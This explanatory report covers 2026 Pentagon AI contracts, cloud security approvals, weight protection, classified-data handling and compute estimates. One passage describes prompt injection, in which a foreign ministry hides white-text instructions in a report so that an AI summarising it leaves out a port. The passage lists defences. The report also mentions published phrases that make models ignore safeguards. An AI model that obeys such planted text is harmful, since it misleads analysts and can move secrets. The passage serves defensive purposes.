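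Hegseth also required the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, which is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A contract can commit the supplier to hand over a model on the first day, but government officials then have to approve it. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil about eight weeks late, and that delay alone was nearly twice the 30-day allowance, although a product's first installation is harder than an update. To shorten such delays, Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not behaving quite as intended).

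### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to drop two limits on military use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company believes the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work.

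The excerpts it published are weaker than the list. They begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which gives Hegseth most of what he asked for. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, so the restriction doesn't apply if neither requires it.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the only dated policy in the published excerpts is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions Pentagon policy without a date. The excerpts therefore don't settle whether later policy changes would apply, though the full contract may.

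The surveillance terms became stricter within days. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including tracking them through purchased data. At least on paper, that closes the gap described above for location data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another, since an agency that collects foreign communications also unintentionally picks up Americans' messages. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision.

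OpenAI's better protection is technical. The company supplies the model only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using the model). Security-cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and if they can see what the classifiers flag, OpenAI can see more of what its customer does than Anthropic could. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a connected one, because a model in a data centre could pick a target and send the coordinates.

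Unlike the red lines, these technical terms appear only in OpenAI's description, not in the contract language it quoted. They may be in the oversight section that the Pentagon blacked out. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the public was being asked to take the company's word, and the public still has to do so for these technical terms.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

Less is known about the agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May. DW reported seven signatories that day: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle was the eighth. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The Pentagon did not disclose the sums. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren still complained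 of "virtually no details" in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

The Commercial Dispatch, citing an unnamed person familiar with one of the agreements, reports that it calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. If this is accurate, the Pentagon was still willing to put such language in a contract after adopting the any-lawful-use policy. The report does not name the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other seven got the same terms.

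| Terms | Text in public | Known only from statements, or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 awards | Redacted contract records | Descriptions of later deliverables |
| Hegseth memorandum | Full text, apart from a classified annex | How officials apply it |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI's excerpts and a redacted amendment | Cloud-only limit, control of the safety stack |
| Eight firms, May 2026 | No contract text released with the announcement | Prices, permitted uses, one firm's oversight terms |

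Documents released by the government may not show a contract's final terms. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft, but the Pentagon and OpenAI now say that the document with the request for "minimal refusal rates" was a draft.

The standard any-lawful-use clause was not public either when a law firm's analysis on LexBlog discussed the memorandum.

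### What a buyer has to settle

GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is the most detailed public example of AI contract terms. GSA designed it for its government-wide contracts, as Alston & Bird explain, so a Pentagon prototype agreement does not automatically include it, but it is still a useful guide to what a buyer should ask for.

**Permitted uses.** The government wants to be sure that a company's policy will never stop a mission. The supplier wants to keep its product out of uses that would damage its reputation or drive away its staff. In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work. The usual failure is a phrase such as "mass surveillance", which both parties can sign because each reads it differently. Worked examples in the contract would help. For instance, the parties could agree in advance whether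 an analyst may run the model on purchased location data, and who decides if they disagree.

**Supplier safeguards.** Neither the supplier nor the military user wants the model to help a rogue insider, but they disagree over who should set the filters. A supplier that controls them can keep its public promises, while a military user needs to know that the model will not start refusing legitimate questions halfway through an operation. Contracts often fail because they permit a task that the model has been trained to refuse. A buyer can avoid this by giving the supplier a set of realistic prompts before signing and making payment conditional on an agreed success rate.

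**Updates and withdrawal.** The military wants new models quickly but doesn't want the ones it already uses to change unexpectedly. Suppliers prefer to retire old versions, because each one they keep running ties up accelerators and engineers. NSPM-11 requires suppliers to get approval before altering a fielded system. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government, notes that agencies can use the contract to enforce this rule. The rule may conflict with OpenAI's right to update its classifiers at its own discretion. A stricter classifier could block work that the previous one allowed, and it is unclear from the published terms whether such an update counts as altering the system.

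GSA's milder approach requires suppliers to report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse or more biased (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency could therefore use a worse model for a week before hearing of the change. A supplier must report that a model has become more cautious only if the extra refusals count as worse performance, so a defence buyer should list extra refusals as a separate reportable change.

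**Data rights.** Ownership of prompts and answers is easy to settle. The June draft of the GSA clause gave the government ownership of all its data and any custom work, and banned suppliers from training on the data, according to PubKGroup. Suppliers want to protect what they bring to the contract, and the same draft protected material that existed beforehand, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). They also need enough access to fix faults. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes an "eyes off" standard in the first draft that limited human review of government data. The final version lets hosting and support companies see what they need to perform the contract.

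Buyers most often forget the data about their own use. A sudden rise in requests to translate one language could reveal a coming operation even if nobody reads the prompts. GSA added a definition of such data, which it calls "government usage context". The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing.

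**Logging.** After a bad strike or a leak, investigators need to know what the user asked, which version of the model answered and what the user did next. The supplier wants some of the same records to detect misuse, though it will resist handing over details of how its model works. Too often the records are incomplete or held by the wrong party. Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor proprietary systems. Suppliers can also lack information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The contract should state who keeps the logs, how long they keep them and who may read them after an incident.

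**Price.** A supplier can charge a fixed monthly fee for each user, called a seat, or charge by the token. Suppose a seat costs $30 a month and a million output tokens cost $18, roughly the price NVIDIA's comparison implied for closed models. Counting output alone, the two methods cost the same when a user generates about 1.7 million tokens a month. A clerk who generates 300,000 tokens would cost $5.40 by the token, and a programmer whose agents generate 40 million would cost $720. An agency with 1,000 clerks and 50 programmers would pay $31,500 a month if everyone had a seat and $41,400 if everyone paid by the token. If it could buy seats for the programmers and tokens for the clerks, it would pay only $6,900. To prevent this, suppliers usually cap heavy use of a seat. The common mistakes are paying for seats nobody uses and buying tokens without a spending limit, which means an agent stuck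 in a loop overnight can use up the month's budget.

**Portability and exit.** Hegseth ordered programme managers to insist on modular systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. A supplier has little reason to make that easy, and would rather the agency build its assistants and workflows in tools that run only on the supplier's platform. The agency may then be legally free to leave but unable to move its work. The agency should keep its own copies of prompts, test questions and logs in a format that other systems can read.

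If the government ends an order because the supplier broke the terms, GSA caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the supplier would owe at most $1 million. If shutting the system down cost $1.5 million, the agency would have to pay the other $500,000.

### The review that NSPM-11 ordered

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October 2026 to revise their buying processes. They do not appear to have published the outcome, though they may have issued internal or classified instructions.

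On 20 October, the Pentagon issued new guidance on buying AI. The guidance implements President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, supplied templates for documenting requirements, soliciting bids and writing contracts. Offices must follow the White House policy but may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

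The guidance acknowledges that the further a seller is from the model's developer, the less it can usually tell the buyer about the model. An office that buys through an integrator may therefore struggle to get the evidence it needs. A contracting officer can now copy Tenaglia's wording on truthfulness, but the templates, as Harper describes them, do not cover NSPM-11's questions about speed and about a supplier's power to change or withdraw a model.

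## Getting a model approved for a secure network

Even with a contract in place, a model can't run on a particular network until security officials accept the risk. Their requirements depend mostly on how sensitive that network's data is.

### Networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon keeps separate networks for different classification levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified data for ordinary office work and reaches the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS is the main network for top-secret intelligence. Some of this intelligence is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which could expose a source or a collection method, so only people cleared for the particular compartment may read it.

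Impact Levels grade cloud services rather than networks, though press reports often confuse the two. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's communications, is responsible for the levels. The definitions below come from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | How Pentagon users reach it |
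|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and unclassified data that needs little protection | Anyone | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which laws or rules require agencies to protect | Governments and their contractors, and sometimes other companies | Approved gateways, mostly from NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors | Approved gateways, mostly from NIPRNet |
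| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal agencies and their contractors, on dedicated infrastructure | SIPRNet or another approved circuit |

DISA's numbering skips levels 1 and 3 because the agency dropped them from an earlier set of six, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

The line between IL4 and IL5 is partly subjective, because it depends on whether a system counts as a national security system, and some guidance lets a commander decide that based on the importance of the mission. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that commanders tend to consider their own missions important. Many programmes build to IL5 as a precaution, because moving up from IL4 halfway through an approval is more disruptive than starting at IL5.

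The official scheme has no IL7. DISA's guide covers classifications only up to secret and leaves anything higher to existing Pentagon policies. An older edition, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), adds that intelligence community policies also apply above secret and that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds. Breaking Defense called the term semi-official because the Pentagon wrote "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" in its announcement of the eight agreements of May 2026. It is best read as shorthand for clouds above secret. A company that advertises IL7 approval has not met a published DISA standard of that name, so a buyer should ask which official approved the service and for which network.

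### Six approvals

A model usually needs the following approvals for an analyst to start and keep using it. The air-gap step applies only to isolated networks.

| Step | Who decides | What they want to see |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud | DISA's authorising official | An independent assessor's report on the cloud's security |
| The model service | The authorising official for the mission | Scan results, access rules, written procedures and the cloud's own approval |
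| The connection | The Pentagon's chief information officer, who approves the gateways | An approved route for all traffic |
| Transfer across the air gap | Security staff of the receiving network | A known source, a malware scan and a matching fingerprint |
| Accounts and logging | The agency that runs the system | Each user's clearance and need to know, and usable records |
| Updates | The mission's authorising official, if the change is significant | What changed, and fresh test results |

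A Pentagon office first has to sponsor the cloud service. An accredited private assessor then tests it against the requirements of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud security, and the Pentagon's additional requirements. DISA's assessors review the private assessor's report, and its authorising official decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. At IL6, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also has to clear the company's facilities. AWS has provisional authorisations at IL4 and IL5 for its GovCloud regions and at IL6 for its Secret Region.

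DISA grants a provisional authorisation to a specific service, not to a company as a whole, so reports that the May agreements "approved" eight companies for classified networks may be misleading. An AI developer that runs its chat service on AWS inherits the security of the AWS cloud, but DISA still has to assess the chat service itself. The developer may also lose its own authorisation if the AWS cloud loses one.

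An office that wants to use a model on a secure network needs an authorisation to operate. Private contractors can assess the system, but only a government official can accept the risk. The official approves a combination of people, procedures and technology for one mission, so an authorisation for drafting travel orders does not cover the same model when a different unit uses it to sort intelligence.

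Carroll describes a hypothetical programme manager who wants to give a commercial AI drone swarm to the Air Force, Army and Navy. The manager first has to find an official with the right authority and time to take the case, and no central directory lists these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. The manager could plausibly approach the Air Force's official for aircraft, the Army's for base security, the Navy's for research, or DISA. One real programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. The swarm also uses raw intelligence, which is usually SCI, so the manager needs a second authorisation, from an intelligence official.

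The manager must then show that the system meets the security requirements that apply to it, which officials call controls. The national catalogue has more than 1,000, and several hundred of them apply to most military and intelligence systems. Officials can decide which controls matter most, but they rarely write their choices down. According to Carroll, this means managers are assessed without knowing in advance what officials will focus on.

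AI is harder to assess than ordinary software. An engineer can point to the code that checks a password, but not to a line of code that makes a language model refuse one request and answer another, so some of the documents that assessors expect cannot exist. An assessor who doesn't know this may blame the missing documents on carelessness. Officials who have a handful of staff and are responsible for hundreds of systems also tend to judge a package partly by whether it looks complete.

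Approving officials have an incentive to wait, because they may have to answer for a breach but nobody holds them responsible for the consequences of a delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes awaited authorisation. The account is too brief for a reader to judge what caused the deaths.

DISA's assessment of the cloud does not cover whether the service is ready to connect to NIPRNet. Engineers have to route the traffic through gateways approved by the Pentagon's chief information officer or, at IL6, through a private SIPRNet connection. A service can therefore be secure enough to hold the data before the people who need it can connect to it.

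The model's weights and the software that runs them enter an isolated network after the malware scan and fingerprint check described earlier. Sending anything out, such as an error report or a log, is usually harder because someone has to make sure it contains no secrets.

**Accounts and logging.** The agency links each account to a person's clearance and decides which files the model may open for that person. It also keeps enough logs to reconstruct an incident. Security monitoring teams often ask for administrator access so that they can investigate attacks. Carroll warns that a team that does not understand the mission could itself cause an outage.

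**Updates.** An authorisation can last up to three years, though many last one. If the system changes significantly in that time, the official may have to review it again, but "significant" has no precise definition. A programme manager can install an update and hope that the official agrees it was minor, or hold it back while operators work without the fixes. A new model version is hard to classify because the surrounding software may be identical while the model's answers, refusals and mistakes are all different.

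### ChatGPT's 203 days

ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is the clearest public example of how long a launch can take. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on 9 February, described its custom version of ChatGPT as "approved for the Department's unclassified work". In June, OpenAI gave an early-July launch date, but the custom version went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement.

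Building the system took part of that time. A former defence official who worked on such tests told Tucker the process is "arduous". Engineers have to find computing resources, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The former official said DISA builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The public dates do not show how long each job took, so the whole delay cannot be attributed to security testing.

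Google's Gemini was on the portal when it opened on 9 December 2025. The Pentagon agreed to add xAI's Grok at around the same time, but Grok, like ChatGPT, did not arrive until 31 August, almost nine months later, when Vincent reported that both had cleared IL5. ChatGPT's approval seems to have continued after the launch. The Department of War released it with a core set of features and said that others would follow over time.

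The time the next OpenAI model takes to reach the portal will be a fairer test of Hegseth's 30-day target than this first installation, because the accounts, gateways and servers are now in place.

### How far behind an approved model is

If a company releases a new model every three months and each approval takes six months, the newest model available to government users is always six to nine months old and two releases behind. For example, a model released on 1 January reaches them on 1 July, when the public has the April and July models. It remains the newest approved model until 1 October, when it is nine months old and the April model arrives.

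In general, the age of the newest approved model ranges from the approval time to the approval time plus the gap between releases. Dividing the approval time by that gap gives roughly the number of releases the government is behind. If the company starts releasing a model every month and officials still need six months to approve one, the government falls six releases behind.

This calculation assumes that officials start on release day and can review two models at once. If they can review only one at a time, they finish the January model in July and then start on the July model, which reaches users the following January. Just before then, government users still have a model that is almost a year old and three releases behind.

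If approval took one month, the newest approved model would be one to four months old, and users would have the latest release for two months out of every three. Cutting the approval time from six months to one would matter more for some jobs than others. An old model can still fill in a travel form, but a team using last year's model to look for software flaws may miss ones that an opponent finds with this year's.

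### Reusing, automating and sharing approvals

One remedy is for officials to accept each other's approvals, which the Pentagon calls reciprocity. Its policy already encourages this, and Hegseth ordered his AI office to speed it up. But officials often cannot find the earlier approval or need permission to read it, and it often uses different forms and a different set of controls. Carroll says the work usually gets repeated anyway. In her example, the Army official rejects the Air Force's assessment of the drone swarm, and the manager builds a second package from scratch.

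Carroll proposes that any valid authorisation should let the whole military use a system, except in excluded areas such as nuclear command and control. Suppliers could then seek out the most lenient official, whose standards would apply to everyone. Programmes already do this to some extent. To counter it, Carroll proposes publishing the critical controls that every official must enforce and having AI systems continuously attack approved software to find weaknesses. That would help, but a central store of those weaknesses would be a valuable target for adversaries.

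Continuous authorisation lets a team release updates without a new review each time. An official approves the way the team builds, tests and monitors its system, rather than one fixed version. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a five-phase replacement for its approval framework, with an emphasis on automation and constant monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. But monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, and Carroll found that programmes rarely achieve it.

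She also found that claims such as "ATO in a day" (ATO stands for authorisation to operate) come from programmes that already had an authorisation, a relationship with the official and automated tools. A company applying for the first time loses most of its time earlier, while it looks for an official and tries to learn the requirements. Continuous authorisation would therefore help the next version of ChatGPT more than it would help a start-up's first model. Even for ChatGPT, the agency also has to test the model's behaviour, because automated scans can confirm that a server is patched but not that the new version gives sound answers.

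The third remedy is to approve a hosting platform once and run many applications on it. The Air Force's Platform One, the Navy's Black Pearl and Palantir's Foundry all work this way. An application designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of its required controls, so the supplier has to satisfy only the rest. But the companies that run platforms tend to favour established customers, and a flaw in the platform affects every application on it.

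The best arrangement for frontier models is probably for the agency to approve the platform once, treat the model as a replaceable part, and agree with the official in advance which changes to a model need a full review. The agency could also ask for each model before its public release. In the six-month example, receiving a model two months early would cut the delay after release to four months. Promising more precise savings would be unwise, because Carroll found no official figures on how long approvals take, overall or by stage. One cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, but the firm's clients may not be typical.

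### What isolation costs

A model on an air-gapped network cannot search the web, so its answers will not reflect a coup that happened this morning unless someone has imported a report of it. An agency can bring in a regular feed of news and reference works, but staff have to choose the sources in advance, and the feed will always be somewhat late. Allowing live searches would defeat the purpose of isolation, because the search terms could reveal what an analyst is working on.

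The supplier also loses its telemetry, the automatic reports that show how its software is performing. On a public service, a company can see that thousands of users have started getting the same error or that a new version refuses too many harmless questions. On a classified network, a user has to notice the fault and report it, and the example that shows it may be classified. If so, someone has to write an unclassified prompt that produces the same fault before most of the company's engineers can work on it, which won't be possible for some faults.

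Fixes arrive late for the same reasons new models do. Suppose someone publishes a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The company might fix its public service the same day, while the classified copy stays vulnerable until the update reaches it. Outsiders cannot type the phrase into the classified model, which limits the danger, but they may be able to put it in a document the model will read.

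Support staff need security clearances, and at IL6 the company needs cleared facilities as well. A large cloud company can spread the cost of these clearances over many government customers. A small AI developer may have only a few cleared engineers. If they are busy or leave, colleagues who understand the model better may not be allowed to look at problems that come up.

### Protecting the weights

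Approval also has to protect the model from thieves. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run and can remove the safeguards. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a US research organisation, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks a developer's defences by the attackers they could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
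| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The routine operations of leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

For the fifth level, RAND imagined an attack by about a thousand specialists working for years with up to a billion dollars. In 2024 it judged that developers could not yet defend against such an attack and would probably need government help to do so. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop a capable state that targeted it specifically. This was roughly the third level of protection, though defences may have improved since.

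A government can guard its own copy of a model's weights closely, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's o3. But the developer still has the original, and a thief needs only one copy. The weights are therefore only as secure as the least secure place that holds them, which is more likely to be a company's research network than a classified data centre.

In NSPM-11, the White House tried to improve the companies' security. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with willing developers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, and help vet staff and strengthen data centres. They may also support security research that companies cannot do alone, the kind of help RAND thought necessary.

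The order also covers malicious distillation, in which a rival questions a model many times and trains its own model on the answers. The attacker does this as a customer, without accessing the weights, so locking the data centre doesn't prevent it. The useful defences are checking who is buying access and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer with weak security can decline. Agencies can also do most of this work out of public view, which makes the results hard for outsiders to judge. Through vetting, a developer may learn that the government suspects an employee without being told why, and then has to decide whether to take away that person's access.

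### Protecting the secrets

A spill, the most familiar accident with classified data, happens when secret information ends up on a system that is not approved for it. Suppose an officer pastes a paragraph from a secret report into ChatGPT Mil, which is approved only up to IL5. The paragraph may now be in the chat history, a saved project, the logs and the backups, and security staff have to find every copy. OpenAI says that data from the portal stays in the government environment and does not train its public models. That should keep the secret out of future commercial versions of ChatGPT, but it is still on servers that are not approved to hold it.

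Information can also leak between two people on the same network. A search system that checks clearances depends on each document being labeled correctly, and many are not. In an August 2026 notice about the Pentagon's classification process, officials described high error rates and frequent over-classification. In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot, to start within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

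Better labels would make AI search safer, but an automated labeling system can repeat one mistake across thousands of documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns of this and notes that an adversary can work out a secret by piecing together declassified material. Language models are good at combining information this way. An analyst allowed to read ten reports, none classified above secret, could get an answer drawn from all ten that should be classified higher. The system should therefore treat the answer as a new document that needs its own label.

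An agent that searches files on an analyst's behalf should have only the analyst's permissions. If engineers give it a single account with broad access because that is easier to set up, it may open files that the analyst is not allowed to see and summarise them for her.

Documents can also contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives the analyst's question and the document's text as one sequence of tokens, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. Suppose a foreign ministry expects spies to steal its trade reports. In white text on a white page, it adds an instruction for any AI that reads the file to leave out references to a certain port. The analyst sees an ordinary report and gets a fluent summary that doesn't mention the port.

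Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this attack because they collect documents from people who want to deceive them. An air gap prevents the model from sending secrets to the attacker over the internet. However, the model could still write a misleading summary, and an agent that can move files could still copy secrets to a folder that more people can read.

An agency can remove invisible text from a document before it reaches the model, plant harmless instructions in test files to see whether the model follows them, and require a person to approve any action that moves or deletes data. Filters will miss some attacks, so limiting what the agent can do is safer. For important judgements, the analyst should also open the original document.

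### Sharing models between networks

The model exchanges that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could save agencies from repeating each other's work. At present, two agencies that want the same open-weight model may each download it, scan it, test it and carry it across an air gap. With an exchange, one agency could do this work and share the checked file and the evidence with the others. Agencies only had to start the exchanges by the October deadline, not finish them.

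Sharing a model file with another agency is easier than getting the model licensed, running and approved there. A closed-model company may have licensed its weights for only one agency or data centre, and the receiving agency may lack suitable accelerators. The receiving official also has to trust the first agency's evidence, and reciprocity has failed at this step before. A model that an agency has retrained on secret reports is even harder to share, because its weights may reveal those reports to everyone on the new network.

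The best first candidates are therefore unmodified open-weight models and jobs that many agencies share, such as translation. A good measure of success would be the time from one agency's approval of a model to another agency's first use of it. If the second agency still takes six months, the exchange has saved it little more than the work of downloading the model.

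## Estimating and obtaining computing power

An agency cannot use an approved model until there are accelerators inside the same secure boundary to run it. A few multiplications give a rough estimate of how many it needs, and help explain why US intelligence agencies could not run the newest ChatGPT models on their classified networks in 2026.

### Fitting the model into memory

While a model runs, its weights have to sit in the accelerators' own memory, because fetching them from a disk for every token would take far too long. The space they need is easy to work out:

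*Weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

A parameter is a single weight, which developers often store in two bytes. Rounding weights to fit in one byte or half a byte saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a good example because its dimensions are public. A US agency might not want a Chinese model, but the method is the same for any other. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights need about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A standard AI server holds eight accelerators, so the model is too large for a server with 80 GB chips (640 GB in total) but fits on one with 141 GB chips (1,128 GB), leaving about 128 GB free.

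The server needs the spare space for working memory. As a model processes a text, it stores some results for each token so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text before writing the next token. K2.5 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or 35,136 numbers in total. At two bytes each, they take up about 70 kilobytes per token.

*Working memory = active users × tokens per conversation × 70 kilobytes*

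A conversation of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 English words, therefore takes up 7 GB, and each user's conversation is stored separately. The 128 GB left on the larger server can hold 18 of them, or somewhat fewer in practice because the software also uses memory. Moonshot stores most of the weights in half a byte each, which reduces the files to about 600 GB. The model then fits even on the eight 80 GB chips, but with room for only five conversations of this length.

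NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell rack is much larger. One version, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 GPUs with about 13,400 GB of memory between them, according to the company's specifications. Fast links let the GPUs work as one machine, so the rack can store a single copy of the model's weights and use the rest of its memory to serve users.

| Hardware | Total memory | Long conversations, weights at 1,000 GB | Long conversations, weights at 600 GB |
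|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 80 GB chips | 640 GB | Model does not fit | 5 |
| Eight 141 GB chips | 1,128 GB | 18 | 75 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | About 13,400 GB | About 1,760 | About 1,820 |

Nine servers with 141 GB chips have as many chips as one rack, but if each server runs its own copy of the model at one byte per weight, the nine hold only 162 long conversations in total. Engineers can spread one copy over several servers, but the links between servers are slower than those inside the rack.

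The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so NVIDIA cools the chips with liquid. An older classified computer room may lack the necessary wiring and pipes, in which case the agency has to rebuild the room before installing the rack.

In July 2026, NVIDIA gave one rack of the newer GB300 version to the Naval Postgraduate School. According to *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026), the rack was the first of its kind in the US military and the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. One estimate, which neither NVIDIA nor the school confirmed, put its value at about $15 million. The school wants the machine for teaching and research, so it does not help analysts on classified networks, but the estimate is still useful for rough cost calculations.

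### From users to racks

Suppose an agency has 50,000 users, 5% of them are receiving an answer at any moment, and each answer arrives at 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

*50,000 users × 5% × 40 tokens = 100,000 tokens a second*

The agency's 2,500 simultaneous conversations need about 17,600 GB of working memory if each is 100,000 tokens long. One rack has 12,400 GB free after loading K2.5 at one byte per weight, so the agency needs two racks.

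It also has to check that the chips can calculate fast enough. The usual rule is two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter per token. K2.5 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token, so about 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active. Each token therefore takes 64 billion operations, and 100,000 tokens a second take 6.4 quadrillion. NVIDIA rates its 141 GB chip, the H200, at about 2 quadrillion one-byte operations a second, so four would be enough in theory.

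A planner who relied on this rule alone would buy far too little computing power. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the text before it, which in very long conversations can be several times larger than the rest of the work. The chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. With 1,250 users on each rack, producing one more token for every user requires reading 1,000 GB of weights and about 8,800 GB of working memory. At 40 tokens a second per user, that is about 390,000 GB a second, or 68% of the maximum in NVIDIA's specifications. Software rarely stays close to that maximum for long, so two racks are the minimum. A third would provide some margin and cover a breakdown.

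Agents change the estimate more than any other factor. If each active user has ten agents working in the background, there are 25,000 conversations and demand is a million tokens a second. The working memory alone then fills 15 racks, which draw 1.8 megawatts and would cost $225 million at the estimated price of the Navy's machine. This increase can happen without the agency hiring anyone or its staff noticing much change in how they use the system.

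The Pentagon has published one real figure to compare with these. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that agentic workflows used 894 million tokens a day during the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. That averages about 10,300 tokens a second, a tenth of the rate in the example without agents. But wartime demand comes in bursts, and there must be enough hardware for the busiest hour. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the text that agents read, which can far exceed what they write.

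The estimate depends most on the share of users active at once and the length of their conversations, which are also the numbers an agency is least likely to know beforehand. If the average conversation is 20,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the working memory for 2,500 users falls to 3,500 GB, which fits in a single rack. A month of logs from a few hundred users would therefore improve the estimate more than a more elaborate formula would.

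### Why separate networks need more chips

Suppose the 50,000 users in the example work on five isolated networks, with 10,000 on each, instead of sharing the same machines. Each network has 500 active users, who need about 3,500 GB of working memory. This is only 28% of the free memory in a rack, but each network still needs its own rack, so the agency buys five instead of two. If it wants a spare in case of breakdown, it needs one on every network, which brings the total to ten racks, compared with three on a shared network.

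Surges in demand make this worse. During a regional crisis, 2,500 people on one of the five networks might want answers at the same time. They would need two racks, and they could not use the spare memory on the other four networks. A commercial cloud company would send the extra work to idle machines. Here, someone would have to physically move a rack, and security staff may not allow a machine that has held top-secret data to go to a less secure network.

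An agency can limit the waste on small networks by buying smaller servers or running smaller models. Either choice gives users on those networks a weaker service than their colleagues have on other networks. Merging networks would save more, but they are kept separate for security reasons.

### The shortage of 2026

By May 2026, US intelligence agencies were so short of the newest chips that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that use classified clouds could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which require Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprinted New York Times story. Anthropic's Mythos model can also run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently, and the White House let the NSA keep using it partly to get around the shortage. OpenAI does not publish the dimensions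 of the newest ChatGPT models, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for them.

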